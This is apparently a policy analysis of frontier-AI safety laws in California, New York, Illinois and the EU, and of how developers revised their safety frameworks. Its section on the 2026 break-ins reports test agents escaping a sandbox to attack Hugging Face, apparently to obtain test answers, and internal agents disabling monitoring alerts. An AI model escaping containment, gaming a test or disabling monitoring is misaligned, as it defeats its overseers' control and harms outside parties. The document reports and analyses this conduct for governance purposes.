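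CSIS finds that the frameworks agree on how to govern a model. All nine ask developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. All but Anthropic's also ask for security measures. They disagree on what to govern, including which companies and models to cover and which harms count. The European Union applies its strictest duties from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between the two lines, so the European rule covered about six times as many. (The true totals are probably higher, because developers seldom publish their compute.)

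The three enacted state laws now differ little in scope. Most of the remaining differences are between the states and Europe, or between enacted laws and bills that have not passed. Massachusetts's bill follows SB 53 closely. Michigan's would add real variety, but it is not close to passing. It measures size by computing costs and, according to CSIS, lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

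CSIS concludes that the states are serving as laboratories. This is a fair description of lawmaking, but the comparison records no outcomes. SB 53 had been in force for less than six months when the analysis ended, and the other laws had not yet taken effect. A table of provisions can show that two bills lost their audit requirements and a third kept its own, but not whether the audits find any problems.

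The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the nine texts were not written independently. CSIS traces the 10^26 threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and describes the same companies, campaigners and academics working on several texts at once. Rishi Bommasani, for example, helped write California's expert report and helped lead work on the European code. CSIS suggests that SB 53's final text then had a "lock-in effect" on New York and Massachusetts. If most of the state bills use the same threshold because it came from one order, their agreement is almost no evidence that the threshold is right.

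A provision's passage is also a poor measure of its success. The rules that became law mostly mirror industry practice, as CSIS notes, and such rules meet little resistance partly because they change little. The provisions with the broadest support may therefore have the smallest effects. They could still be worth having as protection against companies later cutting back these practices, but nobody can see that benefit until a company is tempted to do so. CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator and doubts that they are enough.

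### Does convergence help or hurt?

Two law firms described the result in opposite terms in the same month. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging "common state-level regulatory model", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right. A developer can write one framework and one transparency report for all three states, which is most of the work. It must still file with three state offices, pay fees to two of them, and renew its ownership statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. These extra duties are a minor burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

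The usual argument for convergence is that it lowers compliance costs, but it also makes the effects of state laws easier to compare. In a good experiment, the trials differ in only one respect. SB 1047 and SB 53 differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference led Newsom to sign SB 53. The Illinois and California laws differ in far fewer ways, and because they define a critical safety incident identically, incident counts from the two states measure the same thing.

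Because the three laws share duties, governments can learn less by comparing them. No state is now testing a ban on releasing risky models, a lower compute threshold or a required set of safety tests, so the comparison will not show whether one of those would have worked much better than disclosure. New York was about to try the ban but dropped it to match California.

Even where the laws still differ, developers may face the same requirements in practice. From January 2027, developers subject to California's 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents must also meet the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, so comparing the two deadlines will not show which is better.

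### What the Illinois audits could show, and when

The same problem applies to audits. Audited developers in Illinois can't be compared with unaudited ones in California, because they are the same companies. An auditor who examines how OpenAI follows its framework examines it for every state, so there will be no unaudited group of large frontier developers selling in all three markets.

The audit reports will provide the most useful evidence. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running five tests before each release and implies in its transparency report that it ran them all, but the auditor finds it ran only four. That would show, without a control group, that an audit can catch something disclosure alone did not reveal. Other states could count such findings and judge whether they were serious enough to justify the cost of audits.

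Clean reports would be harder to interpret. If five developers were audited each year, and each audit independently had a 20% chance of finding a hidden deviation, all five would get clean reports in about one year in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Three such years in a row would be much less likely, at about 3.5%. But a long run of clean reports could mean either that companies comply or that auditors are not checking thoroughly. Readers would have to judge which from the section on method, so Illinois has a reason to resist heavy redaction there.

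Audits might also give developers more reason to write vague frameworks. Before 2028, developers may replace "we will run these five tests" with something less definite. All three states make developers publish material changes, so outsiders can check for this by comparing the 2026 and 2027 frameworks with later ones. If the promises get vaguer just before the audits begin, other states should specify what a framework must commit to before copying the audit requirement.

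None of this will be available soon. The Illinois act requires developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the work, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029. The state's first yearly report, due by January 1, 2029, may recommend changes to the law. California could act earlier, since Newsom has proposed independent testing and Becerra has promised to move on legislation in January 2027. If it does, its legislature will decide whether to require checks at least a year before it can read any Illinois audits.

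Requiring audits in California now would sacrifice less evidence than it seems, because waiting would not preserve an unaudited group of developers for comparison. California could add to the evidence by requiring a different kind of check, such as repeating some of a developer's safety tests instead of reviewing its paperwork. Two states would then be examining the same companies by different methods, and anyone could compare how much each method found.

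## Has SB 53 changed what developers do or disclose?

SB 53 has changed some of what frontier developers publish, but nobody has yet shown that it has made their models safer. The available studies have no control group. The best evidence is one researcher's before-and-after comparison of the companies' safety documents. Expert grades are weaker evidence because they depend on the graders' judgment. The companies' descriptions of their own practices are weaker still because outsiders don't routinely check them.

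### What each company published

The large developers had safety frameworks well before SB 53. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the frameworks of twelve developers. All twelve had published one by the end of February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law. The table shows what seven of the largest have done since.

| Developer | Existing framework | Published from December 2025 to September 2026 | Change |
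|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework; five new versions of the older policy | Separate legal document added |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, since 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework | Separate legal document added |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, since 2024 | Version 3.1 | Existing document revised |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework; new safety reports | Renamed and greatly expanded |
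| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, in two versions | Renamed, then rewritten |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 | Revised version | Existing document revised |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, 2025 | Nothing new | None |

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI followed on December 30, two days before the law took effect.

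xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) was close to a relabeling. xAI added a statement that it complied with SB 53 and copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. But Zhu found only nine material changes from the August version, meaning changes to what the company committed itself to, how firmly, or under what conditions. Five were new commitments, three made existing ones stronger and one made an existing one weaker.

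Meta changed much more, and Zhu counted 81 material changes in its April 2026 revision, 57 of them new commitments. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes a new section on loss of control and a new series of safety reports, which are supposed to give test results, the reasons for releasing a model and the problems Meta is still working on. Meta also changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", if the safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Its announcement does not mention SB 53.

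Google DeepMind promised some new practices as well as new documents. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the research organization GovAI, describes tighter security against insiders and well-funded criminals, including background checks and 24-hour incident response. Google also set lower capability thresholds that trigger safeguards earlier. The reviewer thought the new version was better overall, but noted that Google would involve outside parties only "as needed" and did not say who could block a release.

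Amazon may not have needed to publish anything new, either because its 2025 framework already covered the topics that SB 53 requires or because the company had never trained a model above the law's compute threshold, but outsiders cannot tell which.

Anthropic and OpenAI have described their new documents as mostly a record of existing practice. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework evolved from practices it had followed for years. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

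### Inside the legal frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical, and similar weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of these risks except manipulation, which OpenAI considers too new an area for tiers.

OpenAI calls its cyber thresholds "measurable", but it does not publish the scores that would place a model in a tier. A model reaches the second tier when it gives small organizations "substantial capability uplift", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had reached that tier. OpenAI also says it "may" consult outside experts, which does not commit it to doing so. It makes firmer promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to publish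 a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update.

xAI had published firmer numbers in December. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The second standard was very lenient, but anyone with the results could have checked it.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which replaced the December version in June, drops the MASK limit. xAI now promises to apply an acceptance criterion to each risk "incorporating a margin of security". Its section on chemical and biological weapons no longer gives an answer rate either. The new version does add manipulation to the risks xAI assesses and promises a full assessment at least once a year. Zhu counted 24 commitments that xAI had weakened, removed or moved elsewhere,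 10 that it had strengthened and 10 new ones.

Parts of xAI's June text match OpenAI's May text word for word. Both say "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but while OpenAI sets out its tiers in tables, xAI's sections on identifying and accepting risks define none. If developers copy one another's legal language, similar frameworks are poor evidence that they arrived at the same good practice independently.

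xAI may also have broken the law's rule on revisions. SB 53 requires a published justification within 30 days of a material change, but Zhu found no changelog, post or other statement explaining the June rewrite. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a violation, and the company could have published its reasons somewhere the search missed. If it did not, this would be a fairly simple case for the attorney general, who would only have to show that a required document did not exist.

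Regulation also seems to have weakened at least one voluntary promise. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that the purpose was "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the European Union both require a review at least once a year, and Microsoft's new schedule matches that minimum.

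### Can readers see what changed?

Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop developers from abandoning their safety commitments "quietly". Zhu's study is a good test of this claim because it compares what companies changed with what they told readers they had changed.

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of the frameworks. Companies gave some explanation for eight of those revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, Zhu found that someone who read only the company's explanation would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, the company mentioned the general subject but not the particular change. In the rest, 30% of all 392 changes, it did not mention even the general subject.

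The next table splits the revisions at January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The last row also includes xAI's revisions, which came with no explanation.

| | Before 2026 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes not clearly announced | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| Changes not mentioned at all | 35 of 153 (23%) | 83 of 239 (35%) |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |

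These differences are too small to show that the law made anything better or worse. The first two rows compare only three revisions before 2026 with five afterward, and a single company's habits could explain the gap. But the table shows no sign that SB 53 made revisions much easier to follow, and an improvement that large should be visible here.

Two of the five later revisions are poor tests of SB 53. The South Korean company Naver probably falls outside the law, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is not the framework it uses to comply with the law. Excluding those two revisions hardly changes the result, since companies failed to clearly announce 85 of the remaining 129 changes, or 66%.

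Companies also clearly announced a larger share of the changes that strengthened a commitment than of those that weakened one. Across all eight revisions, they failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakening changes and 52% of the strengthening ones. In Google's April 2026 revision, all six weakening changes and two of the ten strengthening changes lacked a clear announcement. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may just prefer to describe their new work.

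Companies did improve on one measure, which is how often they replace a framework file with a different one under the same version label. Zhu found nine such cases, all from before SB 53 took effect. Most of the edits were trivial, but in 2025 Meta changed its framework's scope and its condition for withholding a model this way. The last case was in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the law, so the practice may have stopped for other reasons.

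The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, with help from Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models rechecked a sample and agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed less well on how clearly the companies had announced the changes, scoring about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. They found the same overall pattern in the sample, but rated slightly fewer changes as unannounced or weakening.

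Zhu proposes that laws require developers to list each material change and its direction. A redline, which marks every edit to the old text, provides most of this information. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying explanations omitted or were unclear about two. New York's AI office could require this by rule. It would take developers very little effort, since they must already know what they changed.

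### What happened when Anthropic weakened its promises

On February 24, 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the previous version, Anthropic had promised to pause training a sufficiently capable model until the required security was in place, whatever other companies did. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay development as needed only if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

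SB 53 did not apply to this change, because Anthropic had already moved its legal commitments into a different document. In December it had named the new Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework under the law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The duty to justify a material change therefore covered the first document and not the second, which contained the pause. (SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to a voluntary policy, but openly changing a promise is not a false statement.)

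The law would have made little difference even if the pause had been in the legal framework. It would have required Anthropic only to publish the new text and a reason for the change, and Anthropic published both at once.

Anthropic explained the removal of its pause commitment at length but was less open about the rest of the revision. By Zhu's count, its explanation did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

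Another commitment concerned security audits. The old policy said Anthropic expected to have outside experts test its defenses and to check samples of its controls. The commitment now appears only in the compliance framework, which describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This wording is vaguer, but California can enforce it. Anthropic has also removed three earlier versions of the compliance framework from its website, so outsiders can read the changelog but cannot check it against the old texts. SB 53 requires developers to publish any modified framework, but not to keep the old one online.

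Companies have a reasonable case for keeping voluntary commitments separate from legal ones, because they would make fewer ambitious promises if each one carried a possible $1 million penalty. But the GovAI reviewer thought the separation was unnecessary and welcomed Google's decision to keep a single document. Separation also leaves the most ambitious promises among those the state has the least power to enforce.

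The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Zhu's record shows that this retreat began before SB 53. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Google began allowing for competitors' behavior that September. Anthropic and Meta followed after the law took effect, so SB 53 did not stop the retreat.

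### The complaint against OpenAI

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026 and depended on the wording of one promise. On February 5, OpenAI released a new coding model along with the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

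That framework called for special safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said the safeguards were necessary only when a model both posed high cyber risk and had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had tested the model and concluded that the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the system card.

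The critics had two good answers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear and did not support OpenAI's reading. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already scored higher than any other model on tests of completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. In its system card, OpenAI also advertised the model for "long-running tasks", although a model that works for hours while a person steers it is not necessarily autonomous.

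On the public evidence, the Midas Project had the better argument about procedure, because a company that finds its own rule ambiguous should clarify the rule before releasing a model that might break it. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on how a court would read the framework.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan reported no penalty in February. Zhu's study, published seven months later, mentions none under SB 53, but it was not about enforcement. The complaint showed that outsiders can use a published promise to challenge a release within days. The Midas Project needed a specific promise about safeguards to compare with what OpenAI did.

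OpenAI has since made such a complaint harder to bring. In May 2026 it named the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework, and that document does not tie a cyber tier to particular safeguards against deception or sabotage. OpenAI says the new and older frameworks together describe its practices, so the attorney general could argue that the older promises still count. Nothing in the record shows that OpenAI made the change to avoid complaints, but a company that had just faced one about a specific promise would have an obvious reason to keep specific promises out of its next legal document.

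### What outside checking could add

The dispute over OpenAI's coding model also showed the limits of checking a company from its published documents. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy. An independent evaluator with access to the model and the full results could have judged whether the evidence supported that conclusion, a separate question from what the framework's wording meant.

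Developers already arrange some outside checks voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised Risk Reports every three to six months, and according to the GovAI reviewer, it has said it will seek outside review of them under certain conditions.

SB 53 requires none of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outside party can check its reports. The paper still argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later hold their published frameworks against them. That may deter lying, but a company can also honestly report a weak argument, and the weakness will go unnoticed unless someone qualified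 examines it.

The Illinois audits would not fill this gap, because they will cover compliance, not the evidence behind a developer's conclusions about risk. Ziosi and colleagues think California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### Have the frameworks improved?

The expert grades do not show much improvement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The report found that all five had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

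Meta's overall grade rose from a D to a D+ from the previous winter, while OpenAI's fell from a C+ to a C and xAI's fell from a D to an F. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same grades. These changes are only rough evidence, because the institute added two indicators, on military use and safety incidents, and let reviewers choose their own weights. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, also leads Encode.

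*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria just before SB 53 took effect. Scoring the 2026 versions in the same way would give a better comparison and show which parts of the frameworks had become more thorough.

Even a large improvement in those scores would not show that models had become safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the effect of safety frameworks remains uncertain. It notes that outside checks of whether companies follow them are still limited, partly because there are no standardized audits. To show a change in safety, researchers would need evidence of what companies did, such as whether they ran more tests before release, fixed problems they would otherwise have missed, or delayed a model because of what they found. The published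 frameworks contain promises to do some of these things, but little evidence that any company did more of them because of SB 53.

### California, Seoul or Europe?

SB 53 may not have caused even the changes in disclosure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Seven of Zhu's twelve developers published their first framework that month. The Seoul commitments, which had no legal force, therefore seem to have done more than SB 53 to get developers to write frameworks in the first place.

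The European Union's Code of Practice has much the same requirements as SB 53. Companies that sign it must keep a safety framework, review it at least once a year and record how and why they change it. METR (2025), the evaluation group that first proposed responsible scaling policies, published a template framework based mainly on the Code. A developer that filled it in would have written much of what California requires. OpenAI uses one document as both its full framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its European framework.

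The timing and wording of the documents give some evidence of which rules shaped them. Anthropic and xAI published theirs in the last two weeks of December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so the California law almost certainly determined those dates. xAI's June rewrite follows the European Code's terms and came shortly before the EU's main enforcement powers were due to begin in August. OpenAI's legal framework takes its references to murder, extortion and theft from SB 53, while its section on manipulation and its six-monthly updates on models reflect European rules. Its promise to publish a changelog within 30 days seems to combine the European changelog with California's deadline.

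Comparing companies that face different rules would be more convincing. Of the eight large American developers in Zhu's collection, six published a new or revised framework between December 2025 and July 2026. Of the other four developers, only Naver did. We would expect this difference if SB 53 mattered, but chance alone would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time. The six companies also release new models more often and have more business in Europe, which could explain the difference too.

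A stronger study would look at individual provisions. Researchers could list those that only California requires, such as coverage of the risks from internal use, and those that only Europe requires. They could then compare how often each kind appears in the frameworks of companies that SB 53 covers and companies it does not, before and after January 2026.

Suppose covered companies increased the share of California-only provisions they included from 30% to 70%, while other companies went from 20% to 30%. Covered companies would have gained 40 percentage points and the others 10, which suggests that SB 53 added about 30 points. If covered companies had also gained 30 points more than the others on the Europe-only provisions, the cause would more likely be something about those companies other than SB 53, such as larger legal departments.

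Comparing companies that face different rules could help separate SB 53's effect from that of European rules. Meta declined to sign the European Code in July 2025, although the EU's AI Act still applies to it. Mistral, a French company, operates under European law but probably had too little revenue in 2025 to face SB 53's heavier duties. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks and urged it to publish a full one. This is consistent with California's law adding to Europe's by making companies publish, but it is very weak evidence because Mistral is a single company that differs from the others in many other ways.

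Researchers would have to use documents from 2026 for this comparison, because New York's nearly identical law takes effect in January 2027 and they won't be able to separate its effect from California's after that.

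## What did the 2026 AI break-ins show about incident reporting?

In July 2026, AI models escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into another company's systems. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to California. The public found out because OpenAI announced it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, programs that use tools and take many steps with little human direction. They were supposed to stay inside a "sandbox", a test environment with no open route to the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data sets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).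 Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents got into five customer data sets, but the company found no effect on its customers' other models, data or applications.

OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it did not stop it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* repeats OpenAI's account that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) dates OpenAI's public announcement to July 21. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and Constantin notes that none of these cases triggered California's law.

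More cases came out over the following months. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI's models had also entered government websites in Australia and the United States. By September 30, the company had notified 100 outside organizations whose security or services its models might have affected.

### Going through SB 53's four categories

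According to Pho, state officials said the Hugging Face case fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the case falls outside each one for a slightly different reason.

Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes to them, counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. No public evidence suggests that the agents took OpenAI's weights in July, and nobody was hurt.

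Harm from a catastrophic risk counts as an incident once the risk has materialized. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk describes both behaviors. But access to five data sets is far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Of the incident categories in SB 53, loss of control best describes the July events. Hundreds of agents left the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in and worked for days without its knowledge. However, SB 53 covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. Without that condition, OpenAI would have had to report the case. Press summaries have made this category sound wider than it is. For example, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*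 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the trigger as "injuries or damages", but financial damage alone doesn't count until it passes $1 billion.

The deception category is harder to judge because it does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear whether they deceived anyone, since a program can escape through a flaw without misleading the people watching it. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether the models would deceive their developer.

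Reasonable people could disagree about the remaining question, catastrophic risk. A coordinated attack by hundreds of agents that nobody had authorized is some evidence that a much worse one is possible. But these agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test, and they did little lasting damage. The officials' conclusion is defensible, though a stricter reading of the catastrophic risk clause could have led to the opposite one.

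A later discovery may fit the clause better. Boone reports that in October OpenAI said agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened outside any test and was aimed at OpenAI's own oversight. If OpenAI reported it to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the public may learn only that an unnamed developer filed a report.

Changing these categories would not help with incidents that developers fail to discover. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI learned of this one from its victim. A company that monitors its tests poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. A law that requires reports but not monitoring therefore gives developers some reason not to monitor closely.

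### The same facts under New York, Illinois and European law

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the break-ins probably would not have qualified under their laws either. Their shorter deadlines apply only to incidents that qualify. Neither state's reporting duty had begun by July.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. These incidents include death, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but also serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that exposes other people's data is therefore more likely to qualify under the Act, even if nobody is hurt. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*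 (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable. OpenAI informed the AI Office about it.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Was the break-in reportable? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, according to state officials | No death or injury, and damage far below $1 billion; the deception clause is arguable |
| New York RAISE | No, starts January 2027 | Probably not | Same definition as California's |
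| Illinois SB 315 | No, reporting starts January 2027 | Probably not | Same definition as California's |
| EU AI Act | Yes, though the main enforcement powers were not due until August | Yes, according to Herbosch | Wider definition of a serious incident |

This does not make the European rule a reliable model. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. One likely weakness is that the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that a company places on the European market, but a developer can lose control of a model it has never released. OpenAI had also publicly disclosed the break-in, so the case cannot show that the European duty revealed anything that would otherwise have stayed secret.

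New York's original version of RAISE might have covered the break-in, because it counted some failures of a developer's controls even when nobody was hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether this failure showed a greater risk of critical harm, but it would have had to consider the question. New York dropped that wording to match California about four months before the break-in.

New York may be able to fix its law faster than the other states, because its AI office can add reporting requirements by rule. The office could, for example, ask large developers to report regularly on each time a model left its test environment. A developer might argue that this goes beyond what the legislature meant by a critical safety incident, but the office's power to ask for further safety information is fairly broad.

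### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, a month after announcing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin. It wanted developers to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents and wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

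The monitoring proposal addresses a real weakness, since the agents had been loose for days before OpenAI knew. But monitoring would alert only the company, and the state would learn of an incident only if the definition of a reportable incident changed too.

OpenAI's proposed definition, which Constantin quotes, is also narrow. It covers only conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in meets both conditions. An agent that knocked a public website offline might meet neither, and an attack on the developer's own systems would not meet them either. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents have already carried out an attack of that second kind, obtaining administrator-level access to critical parts of the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI uses a wider standard when it notifies other organizations. Duball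 reports that it also notifies those whose online services its models may have made unavailable. California could reasonably ask why the legal definition should be narrower than the one OpenAI already uses voluntarily.

Some people suspect that the request was partly aimed at OpenAI's competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that a company as large as OpenAI may be able to absorb the cost of these controls when smaller rivals cannot. OpenAI had described the new safeguards as a source of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and said they used a meaningful amount of computing.

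The suspicion makes economic sense. Suppose adequate monitoring costs $50 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 10% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but 0.2% for one that takes in $25 billion. In practice, some of the cost would grow with the amount of testing, which would narrow the gap. A company that has already built the controls after a public embarrassment would also have little more to spend, so a legal requirement would mostly raise other companies' costs. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in looking responsible after opposing SB 53 the year before.

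The proposal could still be right, since small developers with badly guarded test environments could do as much damage as large ones, and a company can have a selfish reason for supporting a good rule. How much the rule would burden OpenAI's rivals depends mostly on whom it covers. If the legislature applied it only to large frontier developers, most startups would be exempt and OpenAI's main competitors could afford to comply. If it covered every frontier developer, the suspicion that OpenAI wants to burden its rivals would deserve more weight. The proposed definition is narrow, which seems a better reason for caution than OpenAI's motives.

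### The attorney general gets a larger number

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

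The investigation revealed more than SB 53's incident reporting rule had. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The state still had few details. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give a full account of the incidents and answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes the state's overall account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. He also said the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

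Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint's title page cites California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It does not cite SB 53. The state mainly argues that OpenAI assured the public that it ran dangerous tests under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state wants penalties, any profits from the conduct, and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices.

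SB 53 could still play a part. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on the violation of another statute, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If one of those policies was in the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53, breaking it would violate that law too. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by both of the OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be $400,000, which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53 and very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count the violations differently, though, and the orders matter more than the money.

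No court has ruled on these allegations, but what they show about reporting does not depend on who wins. California obtained the larger number using general powers that any state attorney general has, after an already public event gave it a reason to ask.

### The "speed limits" bill

The legislature's 2026 session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI's request, and there is no sign that lawmakers changed the incident definition before then. The main AI oversight measures in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) are the two laws on independent auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. In his September executive order, Governor Newsom was still asking for advice on whether to add loss-of-control incidents to the definition.

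On December 7, the opening day of the new session, State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced the session's first large proposal, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Its sponsors, which in California are a bill's outside backers, are Bonta, who had sued OpenAI, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the bill's main provisions "speed limits".

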